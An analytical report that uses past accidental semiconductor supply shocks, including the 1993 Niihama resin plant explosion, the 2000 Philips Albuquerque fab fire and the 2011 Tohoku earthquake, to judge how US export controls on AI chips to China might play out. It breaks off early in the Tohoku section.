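# What past accidental semiconductor supply shocks predict about the effects of export controls

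## How a lost supplier causes a shortage, and what export controls do

A semiconductor supply shock is a sudden loss of part of the supply of chips, or of something chipmakers need, from a cause other than a fall in demand. Chips are pieces of patterned silicon that process and store data in phones, cars and data centres. They and their materials are made in a fairly small number of places, several of which have been hit by fires, earthquakes, floods and wars since the early 1990s. Since October 2022 the United States has also deliberately restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Both the accidents and the controls raise the question of how long losing access to chips holds someone back. The US controls are only four years old, but most of the accidents are long over, so we can look up how they ended.

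It is less obvious whether we can learn about export controls from accidents. Accidents are what economists call natural experiments, events outside the control of the people they affect, so researchers can measure their effects almost as they would in a trial. A plant fire doesn't depend on whether the plant's customers were already in decline, so if those customers later fall behind, the fire is a likely reason. A government, however, chooses its target, and the target often sees the rule coming and stocks up. Studies of accidents and studies of export controls also form separate literatures, and nobody appears to have compared their findings.

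In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) modelled Ford's suppliers on the premise that the harm from a disruption often depends on how long it lasts, whatever the cause. If that's right, a fire and a licensing rule that remove the same supply for the same time should do roughly the same damage, which is one decent reason to use past accidents to predict the effects of export controls. But the durations may differ, because the owner of a burnt plant wants it running again as soon as possible, while a government that has imposed a control usually wants the supply to stay cut off.

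### How a chip gets made, and who supplies the parts

The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* divides the work into four steps:

1. Engineers design the circuit with specialised software and check the design before anyone manufactures it.
2. A wafer maker grows very pure silicon into a single cylindrical crystal, slices it into thin discs called wafers, and polishes them.
3. A fab, which is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, builds up the circuit in layers. Its machines deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive material called photoresist, shine light through a patterned mask, etch away the unwanted parts, and embed traces of other elements to change how the silicon conducts. Then they strip off the photoresist and start on the next layer.
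4. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into single chips, attaches each one to a frame with materials such as epoxy resin, wires it up, encases it and tests it.

Fabrication is the step where the most can go wrong. After the first pattern is on the wafer, a chip may need 1,000 or more further processes, according to *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2026), a staff memo from the US House Energy and Commerce Committee. Those processes use hundreds of inputs, many of which have only a few suppliers.

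The German wafer maker Siltronic and the four rivals named in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) together meet about 75% of world demand for wafers. The United States and Japan supply over 70% of the world's wafer fabrication equipment, according to the committee memo. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The memo credits ASML with making all the machines that print patterns with light, but Nikon and Canon in Japan make older types. Ch

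ip production is also concentrated, with five economies (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States) holding nearly 90% of the world's fab capacity, according to a separate OECD paper on where fabs are. An Intel executive put Taiwan's share of the production of advanced logic chips, the kind that calculate, above 90% in remarks that S&P Global reported in April 2026. Intel makes chips in the United States and has an interest in people worrying about this, though few in the industry would dispute that the share is very high.

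Sometimes nobody knows how few suppliers there are until one drops out. Shon-Roy and Brown of the materials research firm TECHCET write that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was unknown how much the United States and Asia depended on Ukraine for neon, a gas that fabs use. Ford, too, did not know how much it depended on some of its parts suppliers. Simchi-Levi and colleagues examined 4,534 sites and found that a stoppage would have cost Ford nothing at 2,773 of them and a very large amount at 408. Some of the worst exposures were to suppliers of parts on which Ford spent relatively little.

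### Why switching is slow

A chipmaker that loses a supplier can't switch to another right away, because it tests any new material, supplier or factory before using it, and its own customers may demand tests too. The industry calls this qualification. Chipmakers do it because a slight impurity in a gas or resin can ruin wafers that have already been through hundreds of steps, and the fault may not show until the end of the process.

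Siltronic's newest plant gives an idea of how long it takes to add wafer supply. The company decided in July 2021 to build a second fab for large wafers at its site in Singapore. The plant started running at the beginning of 2024, but in 2025 Siltronic was still concentrating on getting key customers to qualify it. It took this long even though Siltronic was an established supplier building on an existing site. The company also uses largely identical machinery across its plants, partly to make qualification easier for customers. Four years isn't necessarily the minimum, because customers would have more reason to hurry in a real shortage than they did in 2024, when wafer demand was weak.

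Fabs can rarely replace one another either. The OECD's capacity data suggest that a fab built for power chips, for example, can't make memory chips, and that process technologies aren't interchangeable even between fabs that make chips with the same feature size. Idle capacity elsewhere may therefore not help a buyer who is short of chips.

*Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains* (Ferrari and Pesaresi, 2026) models suppliers that choose how far to tailor a product. A more specialised part is worth more to the buyers it fits, but it fits fewer of them, and a buyer who loses the supplier takes longer to find another match. In this model, the weakest link in a supply chain is the input most likely both to fail and to leave the buyer without a replacement, which may well be an input that seldom fails. The paper cites a McKinsey estimate that most companies need about three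 months to complete the search for a single supplier. That figure covers business in general, and chipmakers need further time to qualify the new supplier.

### How much output one missing input takes with it

Economists measure how readily a buyer can replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which a buyer uses two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. When the elasticity is high, a buyer short of one input uses more of another and carries on. When it is near zero, output falls in step with the missing input. Ferrari and Pesaresi assume the extreme case, in which output is the minimum of all the inputs:

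output = min(input 1, input 2, …, input N)

A carmaker with every part except one chip has, on this formula, no cars to sell.

A shortage of a cheap input can therefore cause large losses. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) illustrates this with round numbers for chips. If productivity in a $500 billion chip market drops by 5%, then in the long run, once everyone has adjusted, chips cost about 5% more to make and the world is about $25 billion worse off. In the short run nobody can adjust, so a 5% shortage of chips stops production of 5% of all the goods that contain them. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times the long-run loss.

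The $250 billion is close to a worst case because it assumes that the shortage falls evenly on every product, regardless of price. Suppliers ration scarce output among their customers, a practice known as allocation, and the loss shrinks if the chips go to the products that earn most from them. How fast that happens depends on prices and contracts. Elliott and Jackson also cite two earlier studies on timing. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that inputs behave as complements over a quarter, so losing one reduces the use of the others, while Carvalho and colleagues found that inputs are weak substitutes over a year. The elasticity of substitution therefore rises with time, and an estimate from the first three months after an accident is a poor guide to the third year of an export control.

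### Time to recover and time to survive

Two further terms help estimate how long a shortage will last. Time to recover is how long a damaged supplier needs to return to its earlier output. Time to survive is how long buyers can keep up their own output from stocks and other suppliers. If buyers can survive for longer than the supplier takes to recover, they lose no output. Otherwise, the shortage lasts for the difference between the two times. Both terms come from David Simchi-Levi, then at MIT, and his colleagues, who also credit Miklovic and Witty (2010) for time to recover. *From superstorms to factory fires* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and Wei, 2014) brought the approach to business readers, and the Ford study applied it.

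In the Ford study, many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers tend to be optimistic about their own recovery, so the reopening date a company announces days after a fire may be too early.

Recovery can also take far longer than the stoppage. Working with the car-parts maker Denso, Simchi-Levi found that a 10-day interruption at a chip wafer plant could take six to twelve months to recover from, according to the Mitch Daniels School of Management's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026). Limited spare capacity can explain most of this delay. A plant that normally runs at 95% of capacity loses 9.5 days' worth of full production in a ten-day stoppage. It then has only 5% of its capacity free to catch up, so clearing the backlog takes 190 days, a little over six months.

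### A worked example

Suppose a plant that makes 60% of the world's supply of a material burns down. Rival plants can raise their output by 30% of the old world total, and buyers hold stock equal to 1.5 months of total use.

Each month the world is now short by 60 − 30 = 30% of what it uses, and buyers cover the gap from stock. A stock of 1.5 months drains at 0.3 months' worth per month, so it lasts 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 months. In general:

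time to survive = stock / (share lost − share replaced)

If the plant comes back in month five, buyers lose no output, even though the world lost more than half its supply. If it comes back after eight months, they go three months with a 30% gap and lose 0.9 months' worth of output, assuming output falls in proportion to the missing material. If it never comes back, a 30% gap opens after month five and lasts until someone builds new capacity. If that takes 30 months, roughly the time from Siltronic's decision to its first production in Singapore, buyers lose 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 months' worth of output.

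The share lost, which is the number that makes the headlines, settles very little by itself. Small changes to the other assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Change to the example | Monthly gap | Months until output falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 5 |
| Rivals can add nothing | 60% | 2.5 |
| Rivals need two months to get going | 60%, then 30% | 3 |
| Rivals can add 50 points | 10% | 15 |
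| Buyers hold only half a month of stock | 30% | 1.7 |

The example makes an important simplification by treating the stock as a single pool that every buyer can draw on. In practice, companies hold separate stocks and don't share them. One may have six months of the material and another two weeks, and the supplier may favour whichever company called first or buys the most. One company can therefore stop production and lose orders to a competitor even if total output doesn't fall.

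### What export controls take away

An export control is a government rule that bans selling a good, or providing access to it, to named countries or buyers, or requires a licence to do so. The US controls on China restrict advanced chips and the machines for making chips, both of which were in the October 2023 package (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). Since 19 November 2026 they have also covered remote use, so a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters needs a licence for its advanced chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Besides keeping chips out of weapons, such rules usually aim to slow the diffusion of AI capability, meaning its spread from the developers who have it first to everyone else. Slowing diffusion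 means making the others wait longer for the same capability, or leaving them with too few chips to use it widely once they have it.

Each part of the rules corresponds to a term in the worked example. A ban on chips removes supply, as the fire did. A ban on tools limits how much supply rival plants inside China can add and lengthens the wait for new capacity. The remote-use rule closes off a substitute, which is using chips in another country to do the same work. A government can also loosen a control by decree, which it can't do with fire damage. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The "share lost" under a control is therefore set by policy and may change several times before anyone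 can measure the result.

### Five things to measure

To set a resin plant beside a licensing rule, one needs the same facts about both:

1. The share of supply lost, and of what total. A plant may make 60% of one grade of a material and a tenth of the material overall, and news reports often blur the two. For a control, the total that matters is what the targeted buyers used to get.
2. The stock in hand, in months of use. Companies seldom publish it, so this is often the shakiest number.
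3. The forecast at the time. Suppliers lean towards optimism, and buyers or commentators may panic. The error and its direction both matter to anyone judging today's forecasts about AI.
4. The time to recovery or substitution. The damaged supplier may return, or buyers may find another source first, and the two dates can lie years apart.
5. Who lost ground to whom. A shortage that leaves total output almost untouched may still ruin one company and make another. Under an export control this is the result the government is after, since the rule is there to hold one group of buyers back while the rest carry on.

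## The 1993 resin plant explosion in Japan

On 4 July 1993 an explosion shut a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, western Japan, that made more than half of the world's supply of a resin for packaging chips. Some memory-chip prices doubled within weeks. The plant resumed production before the end of November and the feared resin shortage never occurred, but memory chips stayed scarce for another two years. Most of the evidence suggests that the explosion did not cause all of that scarcity.

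Wakakura and Tamura describe the accident in *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*, written for a Japanese database of industrial failures. It began in a ten-cubic-metre drum where the plant recovered a solvent. Another chemical had probably leaked in through a shut valve, and the resulting reaction heated the contents from the usual 40°C to 78°C. Workers cut off the drum's heating, drained some of the liquid and ran cooling water through its coil, but the drum exploded and solvent from broken pipes caught fire. The accident killed one person, injured three and caused about ¥1.5 billion in damage.

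The market research firm Dataquest heard at the time that Japanese police were looking into arson, possibly by someone hoping to move chip prices. If that had been true, the explosion wouldn't count as a natural experiment. Wakakura and Tamura's account doesn't support the idea.

### Why one plant mattered

The resin, an epoxy made from cresol, went into the hard black casing of about 80% of all chips, by Sumitomo's estimate. Memory chips needed it, but processors such as Intel's 486 didn't because they came in ceramic cases.

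Because the resin was a standard compound, its makers could compete only on price. Tech Monitor reported in August 1993 that a price war in the late 1980s had left Sumitomo as the only major producer, and that the company then put all its production in one factory to keep costs down. Dow Chemical had closed its plant in 1991.

Reports from 1993 put Niihama's share of world supply at 50–60%. The memory analyst Jim Handy remembered it as over 90% in a 2013 statement, reprinted in TweakTown's *Industry analyst still unsure of the significance of Hynix fire*. The lower figure is much more likely, because by August Sumitomo had arranged to buy over half its usual output from other Japanese producers. If Sumitomo had held 90% of the market, its rivals would have had to increase their output more than fivefold. With a share of 60%, they needed an increase of about 75%, which is believable for companies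 with idle capacity. Handy also describes the epoxy as the glue that fixes a chip to its package, so he may have been thinking of a narrower product.

### Stocks and the restart

Sumitomo initially said its inventory should last "several months". By August, however, most companies, including Sumitomo, were estimated to have one or two months' supply, and the plant was expected to be out of operation for at least six months. Hitachi expected to run out of stock after October.

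The formula from the worked example gives a rough idea of how close this came to causing a shortage. If rivals replaced half of the lost 60%, a stock of one to two months would have lasted 3.3 to 6.7 months, until some time between mid-October and late January. After a briefing from Sumitomo, an analyst at Baring Securities similarly thought there might be a shortage from early November to January, perhaps only in certain grades.

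Production resumed by the end of November, a little under five months after the explosion and before most of that window. Tech Monitor had reported that one of the plant's two lines was relatively undamaged and might run again by December. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, then declared the shortage averted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* of 1 December. The forecast of six months or more was therefore too pessimistic, whereas Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers usually underestimate how long recovery will take. The association's statement that supply was adequate doesn't necessarily mean that Niihama had returned to its full earlier output.

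No new producer replaced the lost supply. Dow estimated that reopening its plant would cost $3–5 million, and it would do so only if Sumitomo agreed to buy five years' output, which Sumitomo didn't want to do. Dow's epoxy chief, Ken Hawthorn, feared that Sumitomo would otherwise "come roaring back and put us out of business". Chip buyers had far more than that at stake. An extra $30 on each of the 25 million personal computers (PCs) that the industry expected to sell in the next year would have come to $750 million. But it rarely pays to build a plant for a shortage that ends when the usual supplier reopens. An export control that everyone expects to last for years gives new suppliers more time to recover their investment, so it should attract more of them than a fire does.

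### Who paid more for memory

Prices jumped for DRAM (dynamic random access memory), the chips that hold the programs and data a computer is working on. Large PC makers bought most of their DRAM under long-term contracts. Everyone else used the spot market, where buyers pay the day's price for immediate delivery.

In July, Tech Monitor reported that distributors were asking $65–72 for a one-megabyte module that had cost $33 about a week earlier. The *Chicago Tribune* article *Real Chip Shortage or Just a Panic* later quoted a distributor who put the average spot price at $89 per megabyte, up from $39 four weeks before. Dataquest's Mark Giudici told the newspaper that large companies buying on the spot market were paying an average of $55, up from $37 in May. Wholesale prices rose much less. In the first quarter of 1995, a DRAM chip cost only 17% more than two years earlier, according to figures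 in the Los Angeles Times (1995).

| Price | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-megabyte module, spot | $33 | $65–72, about a week later | 97–118% |
| Average per megabyte, spot | $39 | $89, four weeks later | 128% |
| Large companies' spot purchases | $37 in May 1993 | $55 that summer | 49% |
| Wholesale, per DRAM chip | $10.85 in early 1993 | $12.73 in early 1995 | 17% |

The wholesale figures are too far apart to rule out a brief spike in between, and the typical chip may have changed. Even so, the spot price alone would have given a greatly exaggerated idea of what most buyers paid.

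Giudici expected IBM and Apple to get by with increases of around $30 per machine, while hundreds of smaller PC makers would have to add $100–150. That would put the small firms at a disadvantage of $70–120 a machine during a price war. People upgrading old machines did worst, and Loyola University cut back its plan to put eight megabytes in each of the 4,000 computers on its network. It is unclear how much business the small makers lost because of the explosion, since they were already in trouble. Six days before the plant blew up, PC Week's *DRAM Redux?* (1993) covered a DRAM shortage, rising prices and the pressure on small computer companies.

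### A real shortage or a panic

It was reasonable to worry in July 1993. Chipmakers had lost more than half the supply of an input they couldn't quickly replace, and they had a month or two of it in stock. Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices each set up a task force to look for other ways to encase chips. Tech Monitor suggested that makers might save resin by moving to 16-megabit chips, which each need no more of it than a 4-megabit chip. That was sensible but hard to do quickly. Handy, then at Dataquest, explained in a 1995 briefing that the version of the 16-megabit chip that PCs needed was about 18 months late, so PC makers had to use four 4-megabit chips instead.

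But prices spiked while everyone still had resin. Rival producers had been running well below capacity, and Nippon Kayaku, Dainippon Ink and Taiwan's Chang Chun were soon raising output. Handy recalled in 2013 that the industry had found "abundant alternatives" within a week. This is probably too optimistic, since Sumitomo was still looking for sources to replace the rest of its output in August, and chipmakers would have had to qualify any unfamiliar resin. But even if finding alternatives took longer, the industry still had months of supply when prices doubled. The reported surge was also in memory, although the resin went into most other chips too. If a resin shortage had caused the surge, the prices of those other chips should have soared as well.

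Chip orders rose a little, but not enough to suggest an industry-wide rush to buy. The Semiconductor Industry Association's book-to-bill ratio, which divides new orders by shipments, had already fallen from 1.19 in January to 1.1 in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Sales Remain Strong* (1993). It was 1.12 in July and 1.08 in August, and the association thought worry about resin had inflated both figures. By October it had fallen to 1.00. The association also expected worldwide chip shipments to grow by 29% in 1993, to $77.3 billion. Some of that growth came from higher prices, but growth that large would be unlikely if the industry had lost much of its output.

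Resin buyers seem to have panicked, though it was quite reasonable for a small PC maker with no contract to buy early. Memory chips were different because they really were scarce.

### Why memory stayed scarce until 1995

Chip prices had been climbing for months before the explosion. In November 1992 the Los Angeles Times' *Chip Price Hikes Give Boost to U.S. Firms* reported increases of up to 30% in recent weeks and attributed them to demand for cheap PCs and a preliminary US ruling that South Korean makers were selling memory chips at unfairly low prices. Chipmakers were poorly placed to respond, since spending on chipmaking equipment in Japan had fallen by 31% in 1992, the worst year on record there according to Dataquest's *SEMICON/West Seminar* (1993).

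In a 1995 briefing in Dataquest's *Memories Worldwide* series, Handy dated the DRAM shortage to about the autumn of 1992. The causes he listed didn't include the explosion. They were strong PC sales, more memory in each PC, Japanese suppliers' failure to raise investment until the end of 1993, and the late arrival of the right kind of 16-megabit chip. Dataquest estimated that supply fell short of demand by nearly 20% in 1994, when the Niihama plant was running again. In March 1995, 4-megabit chips were still selling for up to 60% above contract prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Up Prices* (1995).

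In 2013 Handy attributed slightly more to the explosion, saying that it had quickly turned a mild shortage into a solid one but that other factors explained why the shortage lasted until the end of 1995. That seems about right, although nobody can say how soon prices would have jumped without the explosion. Gwern Branwen, who argues in *Slowing Moore's Law* that accidents show how easily chip progress can stall, suggests that the plateau in memory prices from about 1993 was a lasting effect of the explosion. The other factors Handy cited explain that plateau better, and they were present before the explosion.

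Handy was a specialist with data on every fab, but he predicted the end of the shortage less accurately, missing it by a year. In his 1995 briefing, he expected the shortage to continue through 1996 with no dramatic fall in prices, but prices collapsed that year.

### Price spikes and lost output

Spot prices can double without any loss of output because the spot market gets only the chips that contract buyers leave. Suppose that large companies normally take 80 of every 100 memory chips under contract and everyone else buys the other 20. If the large companies get nervous and order 5% more, and sellers serve them first, they take 84. That leaves 16 for the spot market, a fifth less than before, even though the fabs' output hasn't changed. Speculators can worsen the shortage by buying some of the 16 to sell later.

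Handy brought up 1993 because of a fire on 4 September 2013 at a DRAM fab in Wuxi, China, owned by the South Korean company SK Hynix. He saw strong similarities and expected the new fire to turn another mild shortage into a serious one, lasting until mid-2015. Unlike the 1993 explosion, the Wuxi fire hit a factory that made the chips themselves. TrendForce (2013) put the plant at more than 10% of the world's DRAM wafer production, and Wang (2013), in *China fire rattles world chip supply chain*, at almost a sixth of DRAM supply.

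The loss was much smaller than the plant's share. Digitimes (2013) estimated in October that the fire would reduce world DRAM capacity by 5.7% in the fourth quarter. Spot prices nevertheless rose by 40%, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Industry Analysis and Outlook* (2013). In the 80–20 example, a 5.7% cut in output would remove more than a quarter of the spot market's supply if contract buyers got everything they had ordered. Just after the fire, TrendForce thought prices might keep rising until the end of the year. SK Hynix and Samsung then raised production, and by late November TrendForce expected contract prices to be flat or slightly down for the quarter. The fire's effect on prices faded within three months, though this doesn't settle whether Handy was right about 2015.

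Smaller buyers were again hurt most. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory-price service, found in October 2013 that second- and third-tier PC makers were running short, while the largest had felt little effect, partly because SK Hynix generally supplied them first.

The price of a scarce chip therefore mainly reflects how worried buyers without contracts are. If restricted AI chips double in price on China's grey market, Chinese developers may have lost a lot of computing power or hardly any, and the only way to find out is to count the chips they have.

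## The 2000 Albuquerque chip plant fire: Nokia and Ericsson

Small computer makers paid more for memory than large ones after the 1993 explosion, but it is hard to tell how much business they lost as a result. A fire in March 2000 at the Dutch company Philips's fab in Albuquerque, New Mexico, allows a clearer comparison. The fab's two largest customers were rival mobile phone makers, Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden. Nokia lost no production, while Ericsson fell about 7 million phones short. In October 2001, Ericsson moved its loss-making phone business into a joint venture with Sony.

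There is good evidence that Nokia reacted to the fire better than Ericsson did. The evidence that the fire ended Ericsson's time as an independent phone maker is much weaker, because most of Ericsson's decline had already happened by the end of 1999. Writers usually credit Nokia with reacting quickly and blame Ericsson's exit on its slow reaction. *Nokia's Supply Chain Management* (Walker and Wilson, 2012), a business-school teaching case, calls it a "fatal blow".

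### A small fire and a long stoppage

According to the best-known account, a Wall Street Journal article from January 2001, lightning hit a power line on the evening of 17 March and caused a fire at the plant that lasted about ten minutes. It destroyed eight trays of wafers, enough for thousands of phones. Staff put the fire out before the fire brigade arrived, according to Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones*, a company history. But smoke and water got into the clean rooms, where filtered air normally keeps dust off the wafers, and ruined far more chips than the flames did.

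The plant's managers promised to restore full production within days, but smoke and soot damage stopped it for months. Their forecast was too optimistic, unlike the supplier's forecast after the 1993 explosion. Perhaps the fire didn't look serious because staff could put it out themselves, whereas the explosion's damage was obvious.

Nokia and Ericsson together took 40% of the plant's chips, according to Walker and Wilson. There is no reliable figure for either company's stock of those chips. Ericsson's can't have lasted long, because the shortage was already reducing its shipments in the second quarter. In July it expected the shortage to last through the third quarter, more than six months after the ten-minute fire.

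### How Nokia got its chips

Philips told both customers about the fire within days. Nokia's staff quickly passed the news to their superiors, and the company already had a plan for such a crisis. According to the Journal, Nokia also began checking on the affected chips every day, even though Philips was still predicting a short delay.

Nokia's managers then went to Philips' head office in Amsterdam and demanded extra resources, and Philips agreed to make chips for Nokia at other plants, including those in Eindhoven and Shanghai. Meanwhile, Nokia's engineers redesigned its circuit board so that the company could use chips from other suppliers. Using other Philips plants was probably faster, since a redesign takes time and a new supplier's chips have to pass qualification.

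Walker and Wilson write that the Ericsson technician who got the news didn't tell his supervisors until early April. By then Nokia was well on its way to claiming Philips' spare capacity. Ericsson had no other source for the chips, as Chopra and Sodhi note in *Managing Risk to Avoid Supply-Chain Breakdown*. It expanded production of the chipsets in Sweden, "in record time" according to its annual report, but still didn't have enough.

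The technician's role is easy to exaggerate. An earlier warning wouldn't have created any more chips, though it would have let Ericsson ask for some of the spare capacity before Nokia had it all. Even then, Philips had a commercial reason to put Nokia first. Nokia shipped more than 25 million phones in the first quarter of 2000, while Ericsson shipped 10.3 million, according to *Nokia leads in phone sales* (Gregson, 2000). Ericsson's more costly mistake was probably its decision, well before the fire, to rely on a single source.

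Investors found out much later, when Ericsson disclosed the damage in July. Its shares fell 7% in Stockholm that day. CNNfn's *Ericsson investors hang up* (2000) reported that an HSBC analyst complained about the delay. Another analyst still thought the fire had hit a display maker.

### What the fire cost Ericsson

In October 2000 Ericsson's president, Kurt Hellström, said the company could have sold 7 to 8 million more phones with enough components (CNNfn, *Ericsson warns on 4Q*, 2000). Ericsson was preparing an insurance claim, so it had a reason not to understate the number. It sold 43.3 million phones that year, so losing 7 million sales would mean losing about 14% of what it could have sold.

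Ericsson reported an operating loss of SEK 16.2 billion for its consumer products division in 2000, and a further SEK 8 billion charge for outsourcing production. Accounts of the fire often cite the total of about SEK 24 billion, but SEK 12.7 billion of it was restructuring costs, which leaves a loss of SEK 11.5 billion from making and selling phones. Ericsson attributed about SEK 3.4 billion to exchange rates, because it bought parts in yen and dollars and sold many of its phones in euros.

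The phone sales lost to the fire explain roughly 20–40% of the remaining SEK 11.5 billion. The division's revenue was about SEK 1,300 per phone, so 7 million more phones would have brought in about SEK 9 billion. If between a quarter and a half of that had been profit, the lost sales account for SEK 2.3–4.6 billion. The fire's true share could be higher, because Ericsson also blamed the shortage for late deliveries, lower prices and unsold stock, but it was probably not much above half.

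Chopra and Sodhi put the lost sales at $400 million, less than half of the SEK 9 billion at the exchange rate of the time. That is only $57 for each of the 7 million phones, when Ericsson was getting about $130 per phone. The $400 million may cover only part of the year.

The timing of the losses also suggests that the fire was only part of the problem. The fire could well explain why the phone business went from a small profit in the first quarter of 2000 to a loss of SEK 2.3 billion in the second. In the third quarter it lost about $400 million, or roughly SEK 4 billion, according to RCR Wireless' *Nokia unscathed, Ericsson not so lucky in 3Q results*. But in the fourth quarter the loss grew to SEK 5.6 billion before restructuring, even though Ericsson shipped 11.8 million phones, more than in the first quarter. By then Ericsson was reporting an oversupply of phones and steep price cuts.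 It lost another SEK 5.7 billion and SEK 4.6 billion on phones in the first two quarters of 2001, a year after the fire.

### A decline that began before the fire

Market shares are the best test of the lesson usually drawn from the fire. In the table, the figures for 1997 and 1998 come from Dataquest (1999), those for 1999 and 2000 from Gartner Dataquest (2001), and those for 2001 from InternetNews' *Mobile Phones in First Sales Drop*.

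| Share of world phone sales | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | 14.8% | 14.6% | 10.5% | 10.0% | below 7.4% |
| Nokia | 19.1% | 22.9% | 26.9% | 30.6% | 35% |
| Motorola | 23.5% | 19.8% | 16.9% | 14.6% | 14.8% |

Ericsson lost about four percentage points of market share in 1999, before the fire, and half a point in 2000, the year of the fire. Its phone sales grew by 39% in 2000, only a little more slowly than the market. Motorola, which doesn't feature in accounts of the fire, lost 2.3 points that year.

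The fire probably stopped Ericsson from regaining some market share. If it had sold 7 to 8 million more phones in 2000, its share would have been 11.5–12%, depending on whether those sales came from rivals or from new buyers. Its share in the first quarter, before the shortage took hold, was 11.5%. So the fire seems to have reduced Ericsson's share that year by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Even without the fire, its share would have been well below its 1998 level.

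Nokia's rise doesn't depend on the fire either. Even if all 7 million of Ericsson's lost customers had bought Nokia phones, they would account for only 1.7 of the 3.7 percentage points of market share Nokia gained in 2000. Nokia had gained about four points in each of the two previous years.

Ericsson's main problem was its products. Dataquest (2000) found that cheap, entry-level phones drove the market's growth in 1999, and Hellström admitted in July 2000 that Ericsson's range hadn't matched the shift towards such phones. That October, Ericsson's board asked for longer battery life, built-in aerials and faster design work, all unrelated to Philips.

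The best argument for the usual moral is that the fire came at an unusually bad time. Hellström said the phone business had been "getting back on track", and its small profit early in 2000 supports him. Both companies were also about to launch phones that needed the Albuquerque chips, and a phone that arrives six months late sells for less. If some customers who bought a Nokia in 2000 stayed with Nokia afterwards, the fire also contributed to Ericsson's collapse in 2001. The sales figures can't rule this out. But phone sales fell worldwide in 2001, and The Independent reported that Ericsson was blaming weak demand for replacement phones, so Ericsson could have had a bad year even without a lasting effect from the fire.

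In January 2001 Ericsson handed production to contractors, mainly Flextronics of Singapore, but it went on designing and selling phones, so "fatal blow" also overstates what happened next. Outsourcing was common by then, and Motorola had signed a much larger deal with Flextronics in May 2000, according to CNNfn's *Ericsson falls on phone exit* (2001). A weak phone business that loses a seventh of its sales is more likely to need a partner, so the fire may well have brought the Sony venture forward, but it's unlikely to have been the main cause.

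The main scholarly studies focus on how Ericsson managed risk after the fire, so they don't settle the matter. Norrman and Jansson (2004), in *Ericsson's proactive supply chain risk management approach after a serious sub-supplier accident*, argue that a company should look for an efficient level of risk, not the lowest possible one. Norrman and Wieland (2020), in the follow-up study *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time*, found that Ericsson was using two contract manufacturers where one would have been enough, and that the caution inspired by the fire slowly faded between 2002 and 2007, when few accidents affected the company. If a government keeps tightening its export controls, its targets have no such quiet period in which to become less cautious.

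### Who gets the remaining supply

The fire hardly affected the supply of phones. World sales grew by 45.5% in 2000 to 412.7 million, and Ericsson's shortfall of 7 million phones was less than 2% of that. By the end of the year there were too many phones. The Albuquerque fab eventually closed for lack of demand, as Shepard (2002) reported in *Philips Semiconductors Closing Albuquerque Plant*.

A shortage can hurt one company far more than the market as a whole. Suppose two phone makers each need 10 million chips from a plant that burns down, and other plants can make 10 million in total. If the companies share those chips equally, each loses half its output. If one company gets them all, it loses nothing and the other stops production. The world gets 10 million phones either way, so a forecast of total output would not show how the loss is divided between the companies.

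Kellogg Insight's *When Supply-Chain Disruptions Strike, Preparation Is Everything* (2025) describes a game-theory model of this contest by Singla, Hopp and two colleagues. Two rivals first decide how much to spend on backup supply or on making their products more flexible. After a disruption, each decides how much of a limited shared backup to take. Both can come through unharmed, but usually one takes customers from the other. A firm gains most from preparing heavily when the backup is scarce and its competitor is much bigger, because a smaller firm has more customers to win.

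By that reasoning, Ericsson had more to gain from preparing than Nokia did, but it wasn't necessarily better able to secure that gain. Nokia bought more chips, and a supplier has good reason to look after its biggest customers when chips are short, as SK Hynix did after the Wuxi fire.

Export controls determine in advance which competitors can buy the chips. When the United States stops a Chinese developer from buying advanced chips, the factories still exist, and the developer's American rivals can buy their output. The controls therefore need not reduce the world's supply of computing power, and their effect should be measured by the change in the gap between Chinese and American developers. That measurement has to account for which way the gap was already moving. For example, someone who compared only Ericsson's market share in 1998 and 2000 would have blamed the fire for a decline that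 was 90% complete before the fire started.

Nokia's quick recovery is a poor guide to how a buyer under export controls will fare. Nokia could buy the missing capacity, and Philips was free to help, whereas a supplier subject to export controls may not be. Ericsson is a closer match because, like a buyer under controls, it had to fall back on production at home. The match is still imperfect, since Philips wanted to keep Ericsson as a customer and was trying to repair the plant.

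## The 2011 Tohoku earthquake

The earthquake that hit north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 damaged Renesas Electronics's fab at Naka. Carmakers and their suppliers, many of which depended on the fab, sent people to help rebuild it, and it restarted three months earlier than first planned. After the Albuquerque fire, by contrast, Philips's customers had competed for the chips it could still make elsewhere.

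The earthquake also produced the best available measurements of how much output firms lose when their inputs stop arriving. For about six months, output fell almost in proportion to the loss of inputs. Estimates over longer periods find much more substitution, which matters a lot when using the 2011 figures to judge an export control.

### Three suppliers stop at once

Renesas's Naka factory made about 20% of the world's car microcontrollers, the small chips that each run one function of a car, such as fuel injection. Renesas as a whole made 44%, according to *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015), a case study by a Kobe University professor who had advised Renesas's predecessor companies.

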